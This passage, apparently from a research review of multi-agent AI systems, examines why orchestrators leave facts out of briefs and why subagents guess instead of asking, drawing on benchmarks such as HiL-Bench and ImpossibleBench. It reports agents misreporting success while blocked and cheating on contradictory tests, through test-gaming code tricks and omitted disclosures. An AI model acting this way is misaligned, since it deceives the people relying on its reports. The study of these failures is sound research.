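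The agents also faced a requirement they could not satisfy. Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies that could compile Linux. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that phase has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so they had it call GCC for that phase, which Carlini describes as cheating.

Carlini does not explain how the substitution was discovered. If an agent recorded it in the project's notes, the agents declared the deviation as well as the loop allowed, but if Carlini found it by reading the code, they failed to declare it. An agent that asked might have gotten permission for the workaround, but asking probably wouldn't have removed the obstacle, since Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations and did not fully succeed. The whole project took nearly 2,000 sessions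 and cost just under $20,000, and Carlini gives no separate figure for the duplicated work.

### Subagents that looked finished

Developers who use these tools daily more often complain about the final report. Tag1's *How to deal with AI Agents that Phone It In* (2025) describes a security review by Scott Hadfield, an engineer at a web consultancy. He had one agent find a website's 25 add-on modules and call a second agent to audit each one. The first audits were solid, but later ones seemed to rest on guesses about what a module did. After 18 modules, the first agent announced that it would combine the six it counted as remaining into a single audit, and that audit was poor.

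The agent announced its change of plan, which gave Hadfield a chance to object. It had not disclosed its earlier guesses, so the second step had already failed. Hadfield suspects that the agent was trading off the quality of the audits against finishing the list, but could judge only from its behaviour.

Claude Fast's *Your Claude Code Subagent Said It Was Done. It Wasn't* describes a case with no such warning. Four agents in one session were each denied a permission, and all four reported that they had finished. One reported loading data into a database it had never touched. This is weak evidence, because Claude Fast has published no transcripts and sells add-ons for Claude Code that are supposed to prevent the problem, but it is one of the few first-hand descriptions of subagents reporting success while blocked.

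Claude Fast writes that the agents had no way to bring up the denial. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that sends a report claiming success could have mentioned the denial in it. For those agents, the second step failed. The third step can also fail in Claude Code's team mode, where an agent's final message reaches nobody unless the agent sends it with a messaging tool. The lead sees only a notice that the agent is idle, which is easy to mistake for completion. The damage depends on whether anyone checks. Once Claude Fast told its agents to put any denial in the first line of the report, a person could resolve each one in about two minutes.

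An agent can falsely report success even when it has not been denied any permission. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes an agent that said it had created files and that tests had passed, though none of the files existed on disk. The agent later said it had fallen into a loop of simulated success. A model's after-the-fact explanation is poor evidence of what happened, and the user does not establish that a subagent was involved.

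In other cases the software around the subagent is at fault. In *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears* (2026), a user of Cursor's editor reported that a subagent requested approval for a command, but the approval button disappeared when the user switched between conversations. The subagent waited indefinitely, and the list of agents didn't show that it needed approval. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and suggested letting more commands run without approval in the meantime, which removes some of the checks. Version 3.17 marks blocked subagents in the list. Artemonim reported a related display error in *Subagents false complete* (2026), in which the editor labelled a subagent as completed while it was still running.

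A parent agent can also have good reason to think a subagent is blocked when it isn't. In *Subagent (Bugbot) completes but result returns "connection was interrupted"*, another report from 2026, Cursor's code-review subagent finished within seconds and saved its complete answer to disk, but the parent agent received only an error about a lost connection. Cursor's staff confirmed that the return channel was failing. The error message included advice to start a new review, but that failed in the same way.

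## How much of the problem lies in the orchestrator's instructions?

A subagent can question a gap in its brief only if something shows that the gap is there. "Use the existing limiter" doesn't show one, because the phrase is clear and fits the first limiter the subagent finds. The orchestrator had the user's remark about many network addresses in its context window when it wrote the phrase, so the phrase may well have looked complete to it.

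### How a brief hides its own gap

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one kind of detail disappears in this way. In the benchmark, a model builds an AI agent for a business. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, then passes the programming to a coding subagent that sees only what the orchestrator writes. In three of the seven tasks, the finished agent receives documents as attachments, with the contents in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator's standing instructions include that name. If the orchestrator leaves it out of the brief, the subagent has to guess where the document will be.

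In one build, the orchestrator (Claude Opus 4.8) asked a subagent to build an agent that checks contracts against company policy. The brief said that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that tried three plausible field names, all wrong, so the finished agent never received the contract. The brief seems complete, and a reader would suspect a gap only after seeing the three guesses in the code.

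The orchestrator lost the field name in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), or 23% of the builds that involved attachments. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 attachment builds. In the contract-checking task, builds missing the name averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others. Weaker models lost it more often, so the missing name probably explains only part of that difference. A script can search for field names, but Srivastava and colleagues could not count lost business rules or customer answers, so the total loss of context is probably larger.

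An orchestrator can also hide a gap by filling it with a guess. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on facts such as the release years of books, some of them too recent for the models to know from training. The orchestrator had no web search, so it had to send subagents to look things up. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5 added a medium to a brief about a recent book, it named the right one only 4–6% of the time. With only the title, the subagent could have found the book.

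On older facts, a single agent with web search and a system that had to delegate both had an accuracy of 0.77. On recent facts, the single agent scored 0.75 and the delegating system 0.66. The researchers identify wrong assumptions by the orchestrator as one of several causes of this gap. A single agent also makes wrong assumptions, but it sees the search results alongside the original request, so it can correct itself. Sometimes the subagent is also at fault. One subagent looking for a film called *The Calamity Club* found the right book in its search results three times, but kept looking for a film and finally guessed 1913.

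### PerspectiveGap

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out what each subagent needs to know. Each scenario describes a team of two to six agents and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model must give every agent what it needs for its job and nothing else. In one test it lists which numbered pieces go to which agent, and in a separate test it writes the actual prompts. One piece is always a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the orchestrator but is no use to a subagent.

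The test covered 33 models from ten companies on 110 scenarios, each in two orders. A response passes only if every agent gets all the required pieces and no others. For the written prompts, a program checks how much of each piece's distinctive wording appears. It agreed with human labels in 712 of 716 cases, although it can mark down a good paraphrase.

The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 came first with 62.0%, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra in second place.

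| Model | Assignment, passed | Written prompts, passed | Both tests, average | Required information present in written prompts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 63.9% |
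| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 13.9% | 95.6% |

A low pass rate does not always mean that context is missing. GPT-5.4 passed only 2.3% of the prompt-writing tests, yet its prompts contained more of the required information than GPT-5.5's. It failed mainly by including too much, and put the distractor into an average of 1.7 prompts per scenario. Surplus information can do harm, for instance by showing a programmer the private tests meant to check its work, but it doesn't leave the subagent without information it needs. In the written prompts of most models (24 of 33), however, omissions outnumbered surplus items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, left out more than a third of the required information, while only about 6% of what it included was surplus. Even a model that includes 95% of the required information would leave out one item on average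 in the scenario that the researchers print in full, where five agents need 20 items between them.

The information that models omit is often background that several agents share. They left it out for 12.1% to 38.7% of workers and 17.3% to 44.9% of reviewers, depending on the team structure. In nine of the ten structures, reviewers lacked it more often than workers. A reviewer without this background has difficulty noticing that a worker has misread the task. These figures come from the assignment test, so the models made the error before writing the prompt. Sun and colleagues note that the resulting prompt looks clean.

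Models also confuse which agent owns which file. In one team, a planning pair writes PLAN.md and a coding pair writes SOLUTION.md. Some orchestrators sent the planners instructions for SOLUTION.md and the coders instructions for PLAN.md. Two similar file instructions in this team went to the wrong agents 23.7% and 26.6% of the time. An agent that receives a clear instruction to edit the wrong file has little reason to question it.

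A stranger error is to put the instruction to read a file inside that same file, where the subagent sees it only after opening the file. The orchestrator can also omit the instruction to report problems. In the printed scenario, one of the pieces tells agents to report difficulties and open questions at the end of every turn, and the orchestrator has to copy it into four of the five prompts. If it leaves the piece out of one of those four, that agent won't know to report them. The researchers do not give a separate omission rate for this piece.

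Telling the orchestrator to think about its subagents did not reliably help. Requiring three smaller models to first list what each agent needed and why did not raise any of their pass rates. A worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points on one simple team structure, but the other two models still passed no scenarios. On a subset of only 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 did best at medium reasoning effort, passing 63.3%, compared with 53.3% at both low and high effort.

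The benchmark scores prompts without running the subagents, so it can't show how many omissions would have spoiled the work, since a subagent might recover the missing background from a file. On the other hand, the orchestrator gets all the information in labelled pieces, which makes its task easier than picking one remark out of a long conversation.

### The same subagents under different orchestrators

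*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve orchestrators with the same pool of subagents, all running on Gemma 4 models. The orchestrator could read only text and only part of the workspace, so it had to delegate. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, divided into 258 rounds of work that programs check. Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the rounds and GLM-4.7 Flash 34.5%, with the other ten between 56.6% and 69.8%. The orchestrator also combines the subagents' results, so its instructions account for only part of these differences.

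Subagents sometimes tried to open files outside the folders that the orchestrator had allowed them, a narrower measure that reflects its briefs more directly. They did this an average of 0.48 times each when GPT-5.5 was the orchestrator and 5.78 times when DeepSeek V4 Pro was. Because the subagents ran on the same models, the twelvefold difference must come largely from the tasks, instructions and permissions that each orchestrator chose. Every refused file is a potential blocker, but Xiong and colleagues do not report how many refusals the subagents mentioned.

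The benchmark's main score multiplies the completion rate by the average of four measures of management:

- the share of granted tools that subagents used
- whether read-only subagents received tools that can change files
- the share of granted files that subagents opened
- whether images and audio went to models that can process them

Fable 5 scored highest, at 60.0%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 53.8%. With every orchestrator, subagents opened less than half of the files they were given access to. The researchers treat this as careless over-granting. Some of it may be caution, since an orchestrator often has to set permissions before it knows which files matter, and tighter permissions could block the subagent.

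New or replaced files arrived before 44 of the rounds and changed later answers. Orchestrators sometimes kept relying on outdated information after such an update. In a scenario about a product launch, one acknowledged a pending correction in conversation but never added it to the document it was preparing. Others treated the new files as extra background and did not recheck their earlier answers. The researchers describe these cases from transcripts and do not report how often they occurred.

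An orchestrator can repeat outdated information in later briefs. Most subagents in the benchmark were newly created rather than resumed, so they could learn of a correction only from the brief or the changed file. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resumed an existing subagent in 5 of its 439 recorded calls. A subagent given an outdated figure has even less reason to ask than one given no figure.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 examples each. The orchestrators could not use tools themselves and chose their subagents from a shared pool of six smaller models. Scores were very low on two of the three tasks designed to test delegation. In one, subagents search logs and measurements for the cause of a software failure, and the other is a treasure hunt on a hidden map. GPT-5.4 scored highest on both, with 10.00 and 10.33 out of 100. Single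 agents built on the pool's models scored at most 3.19 and 2.13 respectively, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

A model judge also rated how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining results was the weakest of the three overall, which is a reason not to blame briefs for most of the failures. But the judge's rules reward a concrete, bounded task for a suitable subagent and don't check whether the brief contains every necessary fact, so a brief like "Use the existing limiter" could score well even if the subagent needed more information.

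Gao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each subagent model does well. Its score on finding software failures rose from 10.00 to 16.42. The notes on the models contributed most to the gain, so the choice of subagent can matter as much as the wording of its brief.

### Rewriting the limiter brief

Anthropic developed its four parts of a good brief after vague briefs, such as the one about the semiconductor shortage, misled subagents. But an orchestrator can include all four and still leave out a fact the subagent needs.

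| Part | A tidy brief that keeps the gap | A brief that closes it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Objective | Add rate limiting to the sign-in page with the existing limiter | Slow down an attacker who is guessing passwords from many network addresses, using an existing limiter |
| Output format | List the changed files and the test results | Also name the limiter used, any others found, and the reason for the choice |
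| Tools and sources | Edit the sign-in code and run its tests | First search the code for every limiter and read what each one counts |
| Task boundaries | Leave other pages alone | Also do not write a new limiter |

The most important change is in the objective. The second version describes the attack the user wants to stop, so the subagent can read both limiters and see, without asking, that only the per-account one will work. The orchestrator only has to pass on a remark it already has, so it doesn't need to know that there are two limiters. The new output format is a safeguard that shows which limiter the subagent chose, in case it still chooses the wrong one.

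Anthropic based its rules on its engineers' experience and has not published a test of each part's effect. Copying exact details such as field names is safer than describing them. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the coding subagent the interface specification as a file, which would keep the orchestrator from dropping a name when it paraphrases.

### Gaps that the orchestrator could not have foreseen

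The rewritten brief removes the need for one question, but the subagent still can't access the database. A gap is foreseeable if the orchestrator had the missing fact before it wrote the brief, or could reasonably have obtained it by asking the user or reading a file. A discovered gap appears only when the subagent starts work. The remark about addresses is a foreseeable gap, and the failed database connection is a discovered one. The existence of a second limiter falls between the two, because the orchestrator could have searched the code for it, but doing so before every brief would fill its context window with the material that delegation is supposed to keep out.

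Even some foreseeable gaps can be filled only by asking someone. Besides the 29 lost field names, *AppSci-Bench* recorded 25 failures in which the finished agent's output did not have the required fields. In 19 of these, the orchestrator had never obtained the requirement from the customer, and in the other 6 the subagent knew it and still made a mistake. The orchestrator could not have put those 19 requirements into a brief, however well worded, without first asking the customer. Better preparation would therefore still have required a question, but the orchestrator would have asked it instead of the subagent. The count is weak evidence about gaps discovered during the work, because the required fields were fixed before the work began.

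*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests when a single agent asks a person for help with discovered gaps. Each task contains three to five blockers that appear as the agent works. To check that the blockers couldn't be found in advance, the designers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written description of database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database. The model's performance dropped most on missing information and ambiguous requests, and least on contradictions, which are often visible in the text. An orchestrator that writes a brief before anyone has opened the files is in a similar position to the model. The designers planted the blockers, so the benchmark can't show how common they are in ordinary work.

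People also seem to discover many of their questions as they work. Human specialists attempting the *AppSci-Bench* tasks questioned the simulated customer throughout the job, with a median of more than 20 clarifying turns per attempt. The models tended to ask their questions first and then build. Only two people attempted each task, but their behaviour suggests that even a good briefing at the start doesn't make later questions unnecessary.

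An obstacle that a subagent does not report can also make the orchestrator's later briefs wrong. In one of the economic look-ups that Stojanovska and colleagues studied, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which refused the subagent's request. The subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending briefs that met the same obstacle. The first brief was reasonable, and the later ones were wrong only because the orchestrator had not been told of the refusal. Across the experiments, single agents answered about 73% of items correctly after a page refused access, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate.

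An orchestrator can prepare a subagent for such obstacles without predicting them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds two items to the usual contents of a brief: the criteria for success and the point at which the subagent should stop and report uncertainty. In the limiter example, one more sentence would be enough: "If you cannot use a limiter that would slow this attacker, stop and report why." Subagents may not act on such a sentence, however. When Stojanovska and colleagues instructed their subagents to report failed retrievals, the gains were limited.

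## Why do subagents guess when they could ask?

Cemri and colleagues told the service agents in AppWorld to ask the supervisor whenever they needed clarification, but the agents did so only some of the time. The Spotify agent asked for its access token, while the phone agent never reported its failed logins. ChatDev has a built-in routine that encourages agents to ask for more details over several turns before they respond, yet the judge still found a failure to ask in 17 of the 200 runs on open models.

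Permission to ask is therefore not enough, and there are three main explanations for why subagents still guess. In the limiter example, the subagent may open both files without seeing that the choice between them matters. It may see the ambiguity but pick a file anyway, because its training rewarded finished work more than questions. Or it may misjudge what the orchestrator knows, for instance by assuming that the brief already contains everything useful.

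The evidence on all three is mostly indirect because it comes from tests of single agents, usually with a simulated person who can answer their questions. A subagent gets its task from another model and often can't reply until its final message. The tests therefore show how models tend to behave when something is missing, but not how often subagents fail to ask.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

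*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each issue, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. An agent then received either the full issue or the summary, and could question a simulated user who had the full text. Ideally, the agent would ask questions only when it had received the summary.

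The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The neutral version said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate version told it to check that it had all the necessary information before going ahead, and the strong version said asking was critical to success. Each cell below gives the share of vague issues on which the agent asked, then the share of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

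| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Llama fits the first explanation. Encouragement made it ask far more often, but it asked about complete issues just as much as vague ones, so there is no sign that it could tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could evidently recognise most of the vague issues, so its main problem under the neutral instruction was that it wasn't inclined to ask. It asked about only 19% of the vague issues under that instruction, but a stronger one raised this to 91%, with needless questions on 24% of the complete issues.

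Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three instructions. When the researchers required questions in a separate experiment, it asked roughly six per issue and obtained more information than any other model. So it could write useful questions, but this experiment didn't test whether it could notice missing information, because it had to ask either way.

These figures count only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that sensibly read the code first and asked later would count as not asking. But the summaries left out more than most vague issues written by real users do, so the gaps should have been easier to spot.

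Models can ask good questions when a gap is obvious from the instructions. In one run, *AM-Bench*, a 2026 test of incomplete tasks, withheld some details of a job filtering bank transactions. An OpenAI model working in Codex asked which company to look for, where to save the result and what format to use. The agent had little choice but to ask, because it couldn't filter transactions for an unnamed company, whereas an instruction like "Use the existing limiter" has no such obvious gap.

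*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* is closer to the limiter example, because its blockers mostly appear during the work. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't find out itself. A question gets a useful answer only if it targets one of the planted gaps. Recall is the share of gaps the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted one.

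| Model | Database tasks: recall | Database tasks: precision | Programming tasks: recall | Programming tasks: precision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

These models, all from early 2026, each asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps in the programming tasks. The researchers suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with a common pattern without noticing it. A database question about "quick pit stops" is easier to recognise as incomplete, since no general rule defines how many seconds count as quick. By this reasoning, a subagent is likely to miss the gap in the limiter brief, because counting attempts per network address is an ordinary way to limit them.

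A model judge also classified more than 3,600 failed traces. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on a false belief, and giving them a way to ask barely changed this. That fits the first explanation well, because an agent with a false belief about what "quick" means doesn't see anything to ask about.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Claude Opus 4.6 failed in another way. In 45% of its failures that the judge classed as alignment problems, the agent wrote in its reasoning (the text a model produces for itself before it acts) that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. These agents completed the first of the five steps but failed at the second, even though they still had a tool for asking.

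Contradictory instructions are useful for studying this because an agent that works around a contradiction has usually noticed it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to conflict with the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer is 2. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that expects a different result from the same call. The agent was told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. Since no honest solution can pass, the paper counts every pass as cheating.

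GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, which involves large codebases. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short, self-contained problems.

In some cases, the agent almost certainly noticed the conflict, because its solution was designed to get around it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to the code so that a second identical call would return a different result. GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text, which let it pass two tests that required different text. Other cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and the researchers could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

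The rates are approximate because some of the tasks were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, found that the alterations had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent given one of those tasks faces a different problem from the one the designers intended.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. With this option, performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little.

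The agents had already been free to explain the problem, but explaining it did not end the run. The program kept returning failed tests and prompting them to try again. Once they had an accepted way to end the run without a solution, the two OpenAI models mostly stopped cheating, so a good part of what looks like unwillingness to report may come from not having that option. The new instruction may also have reminded the agents to look for errors, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

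The prompt's wording mattered about as much. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible, and gave no rule for choosing between them. The strictest told it to stop and explain. For o3, the same change reduced cheating from over 85% to 33%.

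### The same test on 2026 models

Ozer and Nti (2026) built a smaller version of this experiment for newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with five tests, including one that contradicts the specification. For example, a palindrome checker should ignore punctuation, but one test expects it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent was told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but it also learned that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. It submitted a report at the end, where it had an obvious place to mention the conflict.

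Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The reasoning of these three models recognised the conflict in 95% of cases, but their reports clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can notice a problem, have somewhere to report it, and still not report it. The 95% figure would probably be lower in ordinary work, because a contradiction among five tests for a palindrome checker is easy to notice.

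The models' statements were a poor guide to their behavior. In a separate part of the study, models answering as themselves chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers to workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it. Telling the coding agents that a human auditor would review every file change did not significantly reduce cheating after statistical corrections.

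When the instructions added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, cheating disappeared in all 280 runs, including those of two further models that had previously cheated in 69% and 100% of theirs. Without that sentence, the agents seem to have silently assumed that "accepted when all tests pass" mattered more than the specification. An orchestrator can prevent that guess by stating the priority in the brief. This does not guarantee an honest report, because an agent can follow the specification, fail the bad test and still not mention it.

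### How much does training explain?

When a model notices a conflict but doesn't report it, training is an obvious possible cause. *HiL-Bench* notes that most benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result. On such a test, an agent gains nothing by asking, and one that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asked. Training that rewards only completed tasks would likewise give no reward for asking.

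*ImpossibleBench* also found that most models cheated more when they had a full set of coding tools than when they could only submit code, sometimes even when the tools made them worse at the normal tasks. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the models did most of their later training with such tools.

Training can change the behaviour. The *HiL-Bench* researchers rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It asked better questions afterwards, and a model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, which may be one reason the two Claude models behaved so differently from the others in Ozer and Nti's test.

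None of this proves that earlier training caused subagents to stop asking questions. Rewarding good questions would help a model that had learned to suppress them, but it would also help one that had never learned to notice missing information. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward justified questions in only one, and compare them.

### Misjudging what other agents know

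Cemri and colleagues favour the third explanation. They describe failures between agents as a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows and needs to know. They argue that a better message format wouldn't be enough, because the failures also occur between agents in the same system that write to each other in plain language. They add that language models' basic training generally doesn't prepare them for this kind of exchange.

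HyperAgent's Navigator, which didn't report a possible Matplotlib fix, also didn't report one for a bug in pylint, a tool that checks Python code. This time the trace shows the effect on the Planner, which thanked the Navigator for the code and then proposed to investigate how to change the error handling, even though the Navigator had just worked that out in its notes. The Navigator apparently didn't consider what the Planner would need next.

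That is a failure to report, but the same weakness could also keep an agent from asking a question. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments, the lead agent that declared an expert's report missing had noticed the gap but was wrong about who could fill it.

When agents do ask questions, they can also misjudge what the other party knows. In *Ambig-SWE*, DeepSeek-v2 often asked about code details that a user would not know. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions in a fixed pattern whatever the issue. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked what behaviour the user wanted, which only the user could tell them.

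But misjudging other agents can't be the whole explanation. In *HiL-Bench*, the agent knew that a well-informed person was available, but most models still left most of the gaps unresolved. Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise told their agents they could ask questions.

Subagents rarely get that assurance, so the third explanation may matter more for them than for agents working alone. The subagent with two limiters has no sign that the user ever described the attack. It could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the orchestrator knows only what is in the brief, and that a question would just cause a delay.

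### How an experiment could separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different responses to small changes in a brief. With the limiters, an experimenter could run the same subagent on the original brief and three variations.

| Addition to the brief | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| "The code contains two limiters, which count different things" | The subagent does not notice the ambiguity | It now asks which one to use |
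| "A question is an acceptable result for this task" | Training favours finished work | It asks, although it has learned nothing new about the code |
| "The orchestrator has the user's description of the attack" | The subagent misjudges what the orchestrator knows | It asks what the attack looks like |

Any mention of questions may confound the tests by prompting the subagent to search harder for something to ask about, as the exit in *ImpossibleBench* may have done. The experimenter would also need versions of the task with only one limiter, so that a subagent that always asks, as Llama did, doesn't count as a success.

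Some gaps are harmless, and an agent shouldn't be blamed for ignoring them. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, identifies these gaps by running each incomplete task several times and comparing the outcomes. It treats a gap as benign if the agents can infer the missing detail from their surroundings.

The experimenter would then have to read the reasoning as well as the report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write long research answers, sorts responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognising the ambiguity. These categories also suit subagents, since they separate stated assumptions from silent ones. But the third category mixes agents that missed the ambiguity with agents that noticed it and said nothing. The 95% and 27% in Ozer and Nti's results show how many agents could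 be noticing an ambiguity without reporting it. Reasoning text can also be incomplete, so a missing remark is weaker evidence than an explicit one.

None of these studies makes all three changes with the same model. Together they suggest that the reason agents guess depends on the model and the type of problem. Agents often miss hidden gaps, as the GPT models' results in *HiL-Bench* show, but they often notice an outright contradiction and don't report it. The third explanation has the least direct evidence, mainly because most tests tell the agent who can help.

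### Do newer models ask more, or at better moments?

Usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping:

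| Common reason for stopping | Share |
| :- | :- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a quarter of the stops concerned an unclear request or a missing credential, the two problems in the limiter example. These shares cover only the times Claude did stop, and nobody counted the times it should have stopped but didn't. Anthropic also warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. A feature that has Claude plan before it acts may also have affected the numbers.

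The comparison is between simple and complex tasks, not older and newer models, so it doesn't show that asking has increased. Over roughly the same months, Claude Code's longest stretches of work without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Every session had a user present to answer, so these figures describe the main agent, not its subagents.

The public leaderboard for *HiL-Bench* does allow a comparison between model generations, and scores rose sharply during 2026. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3, while GPT-5.4 had 9.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex 4.3. The score is unlabeled, but it is probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, since the two older GPT models have almost the same figures in the original paper. An agent can solve a task only by resolving every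 blocker in it, so the leading models must be asking about all the blockers in most tasks, at least in their best attempt.

Some of the rise may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but about 24 in the paper. This difference is much smaller than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2.

Some models from 2026 ask less readily. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.5, and both usually cheated in Ozer and Nti's test. Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated there, scores 59.0. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if a model that asks about gaps were also less likely to cheat when faced with a contradiction.

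It is much less certain whether the timing of questions has improved. The leaderboard score does not fall when an agent asks needless questions, so a model could reach 77 by asking about everything. The original paper's combined measure of recall and precision would reveal this, but the current ranking uses a single score that probably doesn't include that measure. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains an agent to decide when a question is worthwhile, compared several methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates and found that they could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed.

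Even a necessary question can come too late to save the work. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the main benchmarks for long tasks do not vary the timing of clarification, and methods that teach models when to ask generally assume that an answer is equally useful at any point. For the subagent with two limiters, an answer is most useful after the subagent has opened both files and before it edits the sign-in page.

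## What happens to a warning or an answer after it is sent?

A well-timed answer has no effect if the receiver carries on as before. Suppose the subagent reports that there are two limiters and that it couldn't reach the database for the per-account one. The orchestrator may shorten this to a passing remark, read it after telling the user that the work is finished, or read it in time and change nothing. These are failures at the fourth or fifth step, and most would count as ignored input (FM-2.5) in MAST.

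Two large studies from 2026 show agents receiving useful messages and not using them. In one, groups of agents debated the answer to a question, and in the other, two coding agents worked as equals. Neither study tested an ordinary orchestrator with subagents.

### Corrections that debating agents did not use

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents, typically three, five or seven, 7,300 times on questions in finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming. In most tasks other than programming, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds it saw the others' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. A debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator picked an answer. Some groups had a supervisor who could ask questions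 between rounds.

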